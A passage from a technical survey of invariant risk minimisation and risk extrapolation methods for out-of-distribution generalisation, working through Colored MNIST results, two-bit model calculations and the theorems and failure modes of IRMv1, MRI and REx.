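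The comparison with ICP is less impressive than it looks, because only one of the eight set-ups meets ICP's assumptions. Scrambling the inputs leaves no subset that consists of causes, and ICP's guarantee fails when there is a hidden common influence or the noise in Y changes. The experiment does show that IRM can cope with these conditions. ERM is the fairer baseline because it can be applied in all eight cases. But the data and the true relationship that IRM has to find are both linear.

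### The original Colored MNIST results

Colored MNIST tests whether the method also works with neural networks on images. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training environments and tested them on the third, where the association between colour and label is reversed. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
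|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ERM network mostly follows colour. A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% on the pooled training data, so the network must also have memorised some individual images.

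IRM lowered training accuracy by almost 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. The greyscale network, which cannot use colour, scored only 6 points higher on the test than IRM's. But IRM's network still used colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale network.

Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 among images with a given network output. If the output is equipredictive, the curves for all the environments coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, but they separated at the extremes, where the network was most confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few images there to estimate such small differences.

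The 66.9% makes IRM look somewhat better than it should, because its settings came from a random search that took test accuracy into account, whereas ERM's were arbitrary. Choosing settings by performance in the test environment is still standard for this benchmark, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). But IRM's advantage over ERM doesn't depend entirely on this tuning. When Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM.

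### When to switch the penalty on

The published method depends on changing λ during training, which the objective doesn't show. In a rerun with the original architecture, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) trained for 500 steps, with no penalty for the first 190 and a penalty weight of 91,257 after that.

The timing of the jump matters a great deal. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reports that the original code works on Colored MNIST only if the jump comes at roughly step 200 to 300. With batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, IRM consistently worked fairly well, even without a jump. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* found that a sudden increase after about 100 passes through the data worked much better than a gradual one. It suggests raising the penalty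 when the network begins to overfit the training environments, because overfitting can be detected without test data.

The formula for the penalty helps explain the narrow window. With squared error, the derivative E_e[Φ·(Φ − Y)] is zero if Φ is 0 for every image or if Φ equals Y for every training image. A strong penalty at the start can therefore keep the network's predictions near 0 before it has learned anything about shape. If the penalty comes too late, a large network may have already memorised the training labels, which makes the penalty close to zero whatever features the network uses.

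*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) attributes the first problem to a conflict between the penalty and the risk term. Too small a λ doesn't enforce invariance, and too large a λ stops the network from learning useful patterns. On the second problem, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) compared several variants of a related method on Colored MNIST. All of them reduced the IRMv1 penalty by similar amounts in training but performed quite differently at test time, so a low training penalty is weak evidence that a network has become invariant. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests that a period of ordinary ERM training can probably replace the more delicate schedules, though it did not test this separately.

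### What the original paper left open

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear data, a predictor that is invariant across enough training environments is invariant across the whole perturbation set, provided the training environments are sufficiently varied. They could not prove a comparable result for non-linear Φ, the case that matters for images.

Arjovsky and colleagues also left open what is lost by restricting w to linear functions. The full IRM problem compares w with every possible classifier, but IRMv1 compares it only with multiples of itself. For example, a Φ that is 0 for every patient fails the full constraint if illness is more common in one hospital than in another. But its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both hospitals, because multiplying 0 by any number gives 0. They expect the risk term to rule out such a predictor because it is inaccurate. Some of the curves for Colored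 MNIST had shapes that no linear w could match, which gave them another reason to consider non-linear classifiers.

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, explains why letting w be a small network and penalising the gradient with respect to all its weights doesn't work. The risk is generally not convex in the weights of a network, so the gradient can be zero at a saddle point, where w is far from optimal. The thesis calls finding an algorithm for non-linear w "a completely open research problem".

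*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) offers a partial way around this. Instead of only scaling the prediction, its generalised penalty considers adding small amounts of several fixed functions of the prediction, such as its square or its cube. With squared error, the derivative for a function b is

E_e[ (Φ − Y) · b(Φ) ]

IRMv1 is the case b(Φ) = Φ. The adjusted prediction is linear in the amounts added, so the risk is convex in them and has no saddle points. If the derivative were zero for every function b, then in every environment the average label among examples with a given prediction would equal that prediction, which is the full IRM condition. A practical version can include only some functions, and each one adds another quantity to estimate from limited data.

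Another open question is when invariance is worth enforcing. Under pure covariate shift, ERM with unlimited data and a large enough network would find the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that IRM could still help when data are scarce, because ordinary training tends to find solutions with small weights, which spurious features often allow. In their example, predicting Y from its cause requires coefficients of about a million, whereas predicting it from its effect requires coefficients of about a millionth. With fewer examples than inputs, training would rely more on the effect. But the effect's relationship to Y differs tenfold between the two environments, so an invariance penalty could detect the problem. They did not test this experimentally.

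The penalty and the risk term can both fail to rule out a non-invariant predictor. In the two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues found a predictor that relies on colour, yet has zero penalty in every environment and a lower training risk than the shape predictor.

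## How the gradient penalty can favour spurious features

IRMv1's scaling test compares a predictor only with multiples of itself. Any predictor that satisfies the full IRM definition passes this test, but some predictors pass it without satisfying the definition. Kamath and colleagues found a simple case in which scalar IRM, which enforces the test exactly, selects a predictor that relies on colour more than the ERM predictor does.

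### A colour-dependent predictor with zero penalty

The example is the two-bit model with less label noise. Shape disagrees with the label with probability 0.1. Colour disagrees with the label with probability 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Shape predicts the label better than colour does in both training environments, so the problem looks easier than the original Colored MNIST.

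With half the squared error as the loss, scalar IRM requires

E_e[(φ(X) − Y) · φ(X)] = 0 for every training environment e

Kamath and colleagues look at the odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. ERM, IRM and scalar IRM all choose predictors of this type here. With two bits, every odd predictor has the form φ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Let a be the average of X₁Y, which is 0.8, and let b_e be the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The average of X₁X₂ is then a·b_e, and the condition becomes

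w₁² + w₂² + 2a·b_e·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b_e·w₂

Bottou's method is to subtract one environment's equation from the other's, which leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a). If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a. If w₁ = 1/(2a), then w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), which gives two more solutions. The table lists all four, with ERM for comparison.

| Predictor | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (colour) | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
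|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shape only (IRM) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM's choice | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Its mirror image | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| ERM (fails the condition) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Scalar IRM takes the solution with the lowest total training loss, which is the third row. That predictor gives colour more weight than ERM does and has a higher loss in the test environment. (Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictions they list give 0.30.)

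The scaling test misses the problem because errors on different images can cancel. The next table compares scalar IRM's predictions with the true average label for images whose shape indicates label 1.

| | Colour also points to 1 | Colour points to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar IRM's prediction | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| Average label, β = 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| Average label, β = 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
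| Average label, β = 0.9 | 0 | 0.976 |

In every environment, the prediction is too high when the two bits agree and too low when they disagree. Raising all the predictions would help one group and hurt the other by the same amount, so no rescaling lowers the risk. The full definition requires the prediction to be right for each group separately. The generalised penalty from the previous section would also penalise this predictor if it included the cube of the prediction, because cubing gives large predictions more weight and the two errors no longer cancel.

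Still, scalar IRM, IRM and ERM classify every image identically in this example. All three give shape the larger weight, so each has an error rate of 10% in every environment. They differ only in confidence, so comparing their accuracies would not reveal the problem.

The two extra solutions exist only if a² is above 1/2, so shape must disagree with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRMv1 well known, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the failure does not occur there. The failure also occurs with the logistic loss normally used for classification, but only if shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time.

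### More environments, or a larger λ

Adding training environments of the same kind doesn't remove the bad solution, because the same predictors satisfy scalar IRM's constraint with two environments as with infinitely many. For any fixed predictor, the derivative in the penalty is a straight-line function of β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them, including the test value of 0.9.

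Extra environments can only change which of these predictors has the lowest training loss. The shape predictor has the lowest loss if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Adding an environment with β = 0.9 to the original two would raise the average to 0.45 and fix the problem, but then the training data would already include an environment where the relationship between colour and label is reversed.

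In this example, increasing λ makes the predictor worse by raising the weight on colour from ERM's 0.246 towards scalar IRM's 0.331. ERM's total penalty is only about 0.0000035, so λ has to be in the thousands to have much effect.

The penalty does not favour spurious features in every task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested IRM on text in which actors' names were a misleading clue. Raising λ from 10 to 100 cut a measure of reliance on the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but lowered accuracy on shifted data from 74.5% to 70.4%. At the highest λ, the penalty had overcorrected, and the names pushed predictions for positive examples in the opposite direction.

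### The same failure in neural networks

Kamath and colleagues also ran their Colored MNIST experiment with these flip rates. IRMv1 had done better than ERM with the original rates, but now the two methods had about the same test loss. For both methods, the network with the best training objective did about as well on the test as a predictor that always outputs 0.

The theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM, not equally badly. The results may differ because shape and colour are mixed together in the pixels, so a network cannot adjust their weights separately as the two-bit model can. Kamath and colleagues therefore built a network with one branch for the greyscale image and another for the colour. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with this network, especially when they made colour the stable feature and shape the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.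 The experiments confirm that IRMv1 can lose its advantage over ERM, but give weaker support for the claim that it is worse.

They also found that, with the original flip rates, a learner that chooses a network by its training objective alone gets one that does notably worse on the test than always predicting 0.

### Too little data

Shifting the flip rates by at most 0.005 in three environments can leave scalar IRM with only the zero predictor, as mentioned in the previous section. The equations above show why. Each environment's condition describes an ellipse through the origin in the plane of w₁ and w₂. When shape is exactly as reliable in every environment, all the ellipses also meet at the shape predictor. In a finite sample, shape agrees with the label slightly more often in one environment than in another, so the ellipses cross the w₁ axis at slightly different points. Three ellipses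 then generally share only the origin, which is the predictor that always outputs 0.

Kamath and colleagues calculated that when λ was small, IRMv1 gave almost the same solutions for the noisy environments as for the exact ones, but as λ rose, the solution abruptly dropped to zero. They suggest increasing λ with sample size but don't specify the rate. Another option is to accept a classifier whose risk is within some small ε of the best in each environment, though they don't explain how to do this in practice.

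### Networks that fit every training example

For networks that memorise the training labels, which also makes the penalty small, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* gives a general bound. Let g be the slope of the risk with respect to the multiplier w, and suppose that the slope changes by at most L for each unit change in w. Moving w by g/L in the downhill direction would then lower the risk by at least g²/(2L). The risk cannot fall below zero, so

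g² ≤ 2L · (training risk)

With half the squared error and predictions near 1 and −1, L is about 1. A network with a training risk of 0.0001 therefore has a penalty of at most about 0.0002 in each environment, whatever features it uses. This bound is a ninth of ERM's penalty in the original two-bit model. It matters most when the training environments are similar, because a spurious feature can then help the network reach a low loss in all of them.

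This shows that the IRMv1 penalty stops working when a network fits its data, but another penalty might still work. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a broader result: in some settings, no method that fits every training example can learn an invariant classifier. Their inputs are points in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

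The label y is 1 or −1. The "core" direction μ_c has the same relationship to the label everywhere, while θ sets the strength and sign of the spurious direction μ_s. One training environment has θ = 1, the other has some different fixed value, and the classifier has to work for every θ between −1 and 1. For suitable choices of the other quantities, three things are true with probability at least 99%:

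- a two-stage algorithm that does not have to fit every example finds a classifier with an error rate as low as desired for every θ;
- some linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly, with a margin to spare;
- any classifier that a learner finds with such a margin has a worst-case error of at least one half.

The proof only needs to consider linear classifiers w that are weighted sums of the training examples. The learner doesn't know the directions of μ_c and μ_s, and in so many dimensions, any part of w that isn't a combination of training examples is nearly orthogonal to both. To classify all the examples correctly with a margin, w must put substantial total weight on those from the first environment. Each of these contains some of μ_s, and the examples from the second environment can cancel this only if θ is negative enough there. If w is aligned with μ_s at least as much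 as with μ_c, then at θ = −1 the spurious part at least cancels the core part, and the classifier is wrong at least half of the time.

The direction μ_c is itself an invariant classifier that separates the training data, so such classifiers exist, but the data do not distinguish them from the many others that also fit. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and establishes only that bad settings exist. When the two environments are of similar size and the margin is small, these settings require a spurious signal considerably stronger than the core signal. However, Wald and colleagues found in simulations that several popular invariance methods fit all the training data when there are many more parameters than examples.

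### Repair by a game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the gradient penalty with a game. Each training environment gets its own classifier on top of the shared representation, and the prediction is the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the risk of the average on its own environment's data. The game is in equilibrium when changing any one classifier alone cannot reduce that risk for its environment.

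Suppose that adding or rescaling permitted classifiers always gives another permitted classifier, as with linear functions or ReLU networks of arbitrary depth. Changing any single environment's classifier can then make the average equal to any permitted classifier. So at an equilibrium the average must be optimal in every environment, which is the IRM constraint. This also holds for non-linear classifiers, so the theory avoids the gap that scalar IRM creates.

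In the original two-bit model, the game does not settle on a classifier that uses colour. The best average of the two classifiers is 0.8·X₂ in the environment with β = 0.1 and 0.6·X₂ in the one with β = 0.2. If the second classifier starts at zero, the first moves to 1.6·X₂, the second to −0.4·X₂, the first to 2.0·X₂, and so on without end. With shape, the best average is 0.5·X₁ in both environments, so the classifiers settle at once.

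In the paper's experiments, the game roughly matched or exceeded IRMv1 in accuracy, and its results varied much less from run to run. By a second theorem, the learner can skip the representation and play the game on the raw input, but the theorem covers only one-to-one representations, which discard nothing. In Colored MNIST, no single classifier of the whole image is optimal in both training environments. An unrestricted game on the raw images therefore has no equilibrium, and the result depends on the network's limits and on when training stops.

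### Repair by conditioning on the label

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* traces the failure of scalar IRM to the form of its constraint. With squared error, that constraint is

E_e[φ·Y] = E_e[φ²]

The gradient penalty compares two quantities within each environment, and both can vary between environments. For the bad solution above, both quantities are 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other, so the equation holds in each environment even though both quantities change.

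The alternative, MRI, requires the average prediction given the label, E_e[φ|Y], to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E_e[φ·Y] be the same. In the two-bit model this average is a·w₁ + b_e·w₂, so it is the same in both environments only if w₂ = 0. That rules out the bad solution and its mirror image, and the lowest-risk predictor left is the correct one, 0.8·X₁. The constraint is linear, so the problem has one minimum instead of several separate solutions. For linear predictors, the paper proves that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough.

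The paper tests this on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The paper compares an ordinary penalty with the augmented Lagrangian method, which enforces a constraint more strongly the longer the network violates it and so doesn't need a very large λ.

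| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, ordinary penalty | 0.46 | 0.40 | 86% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.25 | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM with colour made uninformative | 0.22 | 0.24 | 94% |

IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty had collapsed to the zero predictor, since its loss of 0.69 is what a network gets by giving both labels a probability of one half. Better optimisation raised its accuracy to 91%, slightly above MRI-v1's, so part of the trouble with IRMv1 comes from how people train it. But its loss still rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in the test, while MRI-v1's rose from 0.25 to 0.29. Again, the loss shows a reliance on colour that can't be seen from the accuracy.

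MRI needs a stronger assumption than IRM, that the frequencies of the labels and of the stable features are the same in every environment. Neither method significantly outperformed ERM on two photo datasets whose environments overlap little, one of which was Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures.

### Repair by limiting information

Sometimes even the full invariance condition is too weak. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider tasks in which the stable features determine the label completely, which they argue is the case for most datasets labeled by people. In their small example, the label equals a stable bit, and a spurious bit usually matches it. Consider this rule:

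predict 1 if (stable bit) + 0.5 · (spurious bit) > 0.75

The rule is right for all four combinations of the bits, so its error rate is zero in every training environment. No classifier can do better, so the rule satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule it out. But if the spurious feature takes a new value, such as 3, the rule predicts 1 even when the stable bit is 0.

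The proposed remedy adds an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry less information. If the spurious bit matches the stable one 90% of the time, the weighted sum in the rule carries 1.47 bits, while the stable bit alone carries 1. Both allow perfect classification in training, so the bottleneck selects the stable bit. A bottleneck without environment labels can discard the wrong feature, as an earlier section explained, so Ahuja and colleagues combine it with the invariance constraint.

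Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classification, the combination can work whether or not the stable features completely determine the label. The guarantee requires the stable features to cover the same range of values in training and test, and they show that no algorithm can guarantee good performance without that overlap. They report improvements on synthetic tests and several real datasets, but *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* tried the combined method on its own dataset of synthetic wave patterns and found it significantly worse than MRI-v1.

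### Repair by extrapolating the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* attributes IRMv1's failures to training environments that are too similar and networks that are too flexible. It therefore tries to imitate more varied environments without collecting new data. The idea comes from risk extrapolation, the subject of the next section, which gives some environments negative weights to go beyond mixtures of the training environments.

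Weighting works neatly for quantities that are averages over the data, but the IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average. The method squares each example's derivative before averaging:

J_e = E_e[(derivative of the loss on one example)²]

One variant, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest weighted sum of the J_e, where the weights can be negative. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance across environments.

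Squaring before averaging stops the shape predictor's errors from cancelling. In the original two-bit model, its J_e is therefore 0.1875 in both training environments, whereas its IRMv1 penalty is zero. ERM has a lower total, with a J_e of 0.099 in one environment and 0.180 in the other. ERM does worse only on the difference between environments, so the method must give that difference enough weight to favour shape.

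On a regression with five causes and five effects, IRMv1's error on the causal coefficients grew from 0.487 to 1.418 as the two training environments became more alike, and mm-IRMv1's grew from 0.218 to 1.006. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which in some cases vary widely, but both increases are consistent with the diagnosis.

The evidence about network size is weaker. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST for networks with about 0.3 million and 11.7 million parameters.

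| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| v-IRMv1 | 65.9% | 68.1% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 67.0% | 66.8% |

IRMv1 lost only one point with the larger network, which is within the variation between runs. The gains from the new penalties are modest. Averaged over four image datasets, v-IRMv1 raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while mm-IRMv1 lowered it to 68.0%. The Colored MNIST experiments also used data from the test environment to choose the settings.

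### Measuring invariance directly

Because accuracy and a low training penalty can both be misleading, a separate measure of invariance would be useful. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose one based on reweighting. Take the relationship between Φ and Y in environment e′, apply it to the inputs of environment e, and call the average prediction q(e, e′). If Φ is equipredictive, this equals q(e, e), the average label in e. The criterion is

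CRIC = Σ (q(e, e′) − q(e, e))² for Φ / the same sum for the raw input

The sums run over all pairs of training environments. ERM scores 1 by construction, and lower is better. A constant representation can score 0, so Tang and Liu recommend using the criterion alongside a measure of accuracy.

The criterion compares only overall averages, so it can miss large changes that cancel. In the two-bit model, colour relates to the label differently in each environment, but the average label is always 0 and so is every q. The score is therefore 0/0 for both colour and shape. Tang and Liu's simulations have the same problem. The true value of every q in them is 0, but their proof that the estimate converges requires a positive denominator.

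A bigger concern is how the paper estimates the criterion. It uses one fitted predictor f for all environments instead of estimating the relationship between Φ and Y separately in each. But reweighting the average of f from e′ to e gives the average of f in e, so the difference is zero for any f, invariant or not, apart from sampling error and errors in the weights. On US stock data, with each year as an environment, IRMv1 scored 0.168 in training and a form of risk extrapolation scored 0.021. Both methods could have got these scores just because their predictions varied less than ERM's.

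A more direct check is to plot the average label at each value of the network's output, as Arjovsky and colleagues did for Colored MNIST. In the two-bit example at the start of this section, this check reveals the problem from training data alone, because where scalar IRM predicts 0.294, the average label is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other.

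## Risk extrapolation: making the losses equal across environments

In the two-bit example where scalar IRM fails, scalar IRM's predictor has losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in the two training environments, while the shape predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both. The difference between 0.15 and 0.17 suggests that scalar IRM's predictor uses something unstable. Risk extrapolation (REx) therefore looks for a predictor whose risk is both low and equal in every training environment.

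In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues assume that new environments in the perturbation set differ from the training environments in the same ways that the training environments differ from each other, but perhaps by much more. If a predictor's risk rises from one training environment to the next, it may keep rising in environments that differ further in the same direction.

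### Weights below zero

Group DRO covers only mixtures of the training environments, which is why it could not cover the search engine's Wednesday traffic, with its weights of −1 and 2. Minimax risk extrapolation, or MM-REx, allows such weights down to a limit λ_min:

R_MM-REx(f) = max over λ of Σ λ_e R_e(f), where Σ λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ λ_min

If λ_min is 0, this is group DRO. If it is negative, the maximum puts the weight λ_min on every environment except the worst, which gets all the remaining weight. With m training environments, the objective is therefore

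R_MM-REx(f) = (1 − m·λ_min) · max R_e(f) + λ_min · Σ R_e(f)

If a predictor has risks of 0.2 and 0.3 in two environments and λ_min = −1, the objective is 3 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, which continues the trend from 0.2 to 0.3 by one more step. If the first risk falls to 0.1 and the second stays at 0.3, the objective rises to 0.5. Lowering the risk in the easier environment can therefore worsen the objective, and the method may raise the training loss to make the risks more equal.

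As with mixtures, a weighted sum of risks is the risk on the same weighted sum of the distributions, even if some weights are negative. In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, a weight of −1 on the environment with β = 0.1 and 2 on the one with β = 0.2 gives the environment with β = 0.3. Lower values of λ_min allow larger values of β. The table shows the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ that minimises each objective in this model, with half the squared error as the loss.

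| Objective | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (colour) | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.2 | Test loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Group DRO (λ_min = 0) | 0.352 | 0.495 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.230 | 0.279 | 0.621 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −2 | 0.485 | 0.152 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −3 or lower | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

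As λ_min falls from 0, both training losses rise and the test loss drops by more than half. At λ_min = −3, the perturbation set includes β = 0.5, which makes the shape predictor optimal by Koyama and Yamaguchi's controllability argument. Including the test environment would require λ_min = −7, but the learner doesn't need to extrapolate that far.

Extrapolation can also produce distributions that no data can have. Weights of 3 and −2, for example, correspond to β = −0.1, a negative probability that colour disagrees with the label. This does no harm here, because a predictor that relies on colour has its lowest risk in that direction. But Krueger and colleagues warn that negative weights can make the extrapolated risks non-convex even if the original risks are convex, so existing convergence guarantees for group DRO may not apply.

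### A penalty on the variance

Variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, replaces the maximum with a penalty:

R_V-REx(f) = γ · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)) + Σ R_e(f)

The weight γ is β in the original paper, but β is already the colour's flip rate here. Setting γ = 0 gives ERM with equal weight on each environment, and as γ goes to infinity the risks have to become equal.

With two training environments, MM-REx is equivalent to ERM plus a multiple of |R₁ − R₂|, while V-REx uses the square of that difference. In the two-bit model, the variance of ERM's risks is only 0.0026, so the shape predictor has a lower V-REx objective than ERM's predictor only if γ is above about 120. No finite γ leads exactly to the shape predictor, because when the risks are almost equal, the square of their difference is so small that relying slightly on colour still lowers the objective. MM-REx reaches the shape predictor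 exactly, but its gradient jumps whenever a different environment becomes the one with the highest risk. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

The trade-off also appears on Colored MNIST images. Of the penalty weights tested, 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk in the two training environments, which made it the best choice by group DRO's criterion. Larger weights raised the training risks but made performance more consistent across environments, because the network relied less on colour.

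### No representation anywhere

Neither form of REx constructs an equipredictive representation. REx has no Φ or separate classifier, and it does not compare P(Y|Φ) between environments. The penalty depends on only one number per environment, the loss, so it tests for a stable relationship only indirectly.

The indirect test works in the two-bit model. The risk of w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ depends on β unless w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 2, and with w₁ = 2 the loss is at least 1.5. The best predictor with equal risks is therefore 0.5·X₁. With the lower flip rates that mislead scalar IRM, the same calculation gives 0.8·X₁, which is also correct. Predicting 0 for every image also gives equal risks, but the sum of the risks rules it out.

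Looking only at risk has an advantage under covariate shift, where the whole input is equipredictive and IRM has nothing to remove. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must guess whether an input is "costly" or "cheap" without any useful information about it. Suppose the loss is 4 for missing a "costly" input and 1 for a false alarm. If "costly" inputs make up 40% of one training environment and 50% of the other, ERM and group DRO both always guess "costly". Their loss is 0.6 and 0.5 in training, but 1 in an environment where every input is "cheap". The only rule with equal risks is to guess "costly" 80% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.8 whatever the mix of inputs. This rule has a higher loss in training but the lowest possible worst-case risk.

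### Two theorems on recovering the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to identify how Y depends on its causes. Their theorems concern the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal across environments. They assume that the input includes all the direct causes of Y and that environments differ only through interventions on the input variables.

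The first theorem covers linear structural equation models with squared error. If the environments include three interventions on each input variable that set it to different constants, the predictor must have the true causal coefficients, so an effect of Y gets a coefficient of zero.

A small example shows why the theorem requires three interventions. Suppose Y is X₁ plus noise with variance 1, and the predictor is 0.5·X₁, which has the wrong coefficient. When an intervention sets X₁ to x, the mean squared error is 0.25x² + 1. This is 1.25 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so two interventions can fail to reveal the mistake. A third at x = 2 reveals it, because the error there is 2. In general, any wrong coefficient makes the risk a quadratic function of x, and a quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points. The proof applies this to the last variable in causal order that has a wrong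 coefficient, so that the intervention doesn't change the other variables with wrong coefficients.

The second theorem does not assume linearity. The model can output a full distribution for Y, and the loss is one that only the true distribution minimises, such as log loss. If the risks are equal over all possible interventions on the inputs, the predictor must give the true distribution of Y for every input. Any other predictor is wrong at some input x, and an intervention that always produces x reveals the error. The theorem requires infinitely many environments, so Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into the principle.

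Both results assume homoskedasticity, meaning that Y is equally predictable at every input, so a perfect model has the same expected loss everywhere. Without this assumption, the true mechanism can have different risks in different environments, and REx would reject it. Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption for shape, because the label disagrees with the shape 25% of the time for every digit. Invariant causal prediction requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, whereas REx requires only the same average loss.

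### Experiments with colour and covariate shift

For Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept all of Arjovsky and colleagues' settings, chosen partly by test accuracy, and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% ± 1.0 | 68.7% ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4% ± 1.8 | 66.1% ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9% ± 0.3 | 22.3% ± 4.6 |
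| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |

V-REx beats IRM by less than the spread of IRM's results, so the two methods perform about equally well. Group DRO relied on colour, as expected.

IRM ignores covariate shift and REx does not, so a combination of covariate shift and an unstable colour should favour REx. To test this, Krueger and colleagues built three variants of the task. Each one adds a difference between the training environments, controlled by a number p:

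- in the first, the share of digits from 0 to 4 varies, which also changes P(Y);
- in the second, the mix of digits within each class varies;
- in the third, there are two shades of red and two of green, and the share of each shade varies.

The training environments do not overlap in the feature that varies at p = 0, and the added shift disappears at p = 0.5. V-REx did significantly better than IRM in all three variants with the original settings.

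Those settings might have suited V-REx by luck, so they also tried 340 random combinations of hyperparameters for each value of p. With strong shifts, IRM never beat random guessing. V-REx did so in 4.4% of runs in the first variant and 23.7% in the second, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% in the third at p = 0.2. V-REx can solve problems on which IRM fails, but 2.0% of 340 is only about seven runs. When p was above 0.5, IRM had more successful settings, and V-REx more often had higher accuracy in the test than in training, which usually means a network has learned to predict the opposite of the colour.

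In the control experiments, an agent controlling a simulated robot observed a noisy version of the robot's state, plus exact copies of one or two state variables multiplied by a constant. The constant was 1 or 2 in training and 3 in testing. Because the copies had no noise, they predicted rewards better than the rest of the observation did, but their relationship to the reward changed with the constant. Krueger and colleagues tuned the methods on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and tested them on two others, a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. Over ten runs per task, REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. The noise level also varies in these tasks, which should favour IRM, so the result suggests that robustness to covariate shift mattered more. On DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, V-REx and ERM performed about equally.

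### When the noise in the target changes

The linear model with one cause and one effect shows how equal risks can select the wrong variable. X₁ has variance s₁², Y is X₁ plus noise with variance s_Y², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance s₂². The predictor a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ has a mean squared error of

(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² · s₁² + (a₂ − 1)² · s_Y² + a₂² · s₂²

If a variance changes between environments, the risk stays equal only if the bracket in front of it is zero. (Changes in two variances could cancel by coincidence, but not across many varied environments.) Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, go through the possible cases:

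| What changes | Best predictor with equal risks |
|---|---|
| s₂, with or without s₁ | X₁, the cause |
| s_Y, with or without s₁ | X₂, the effect |
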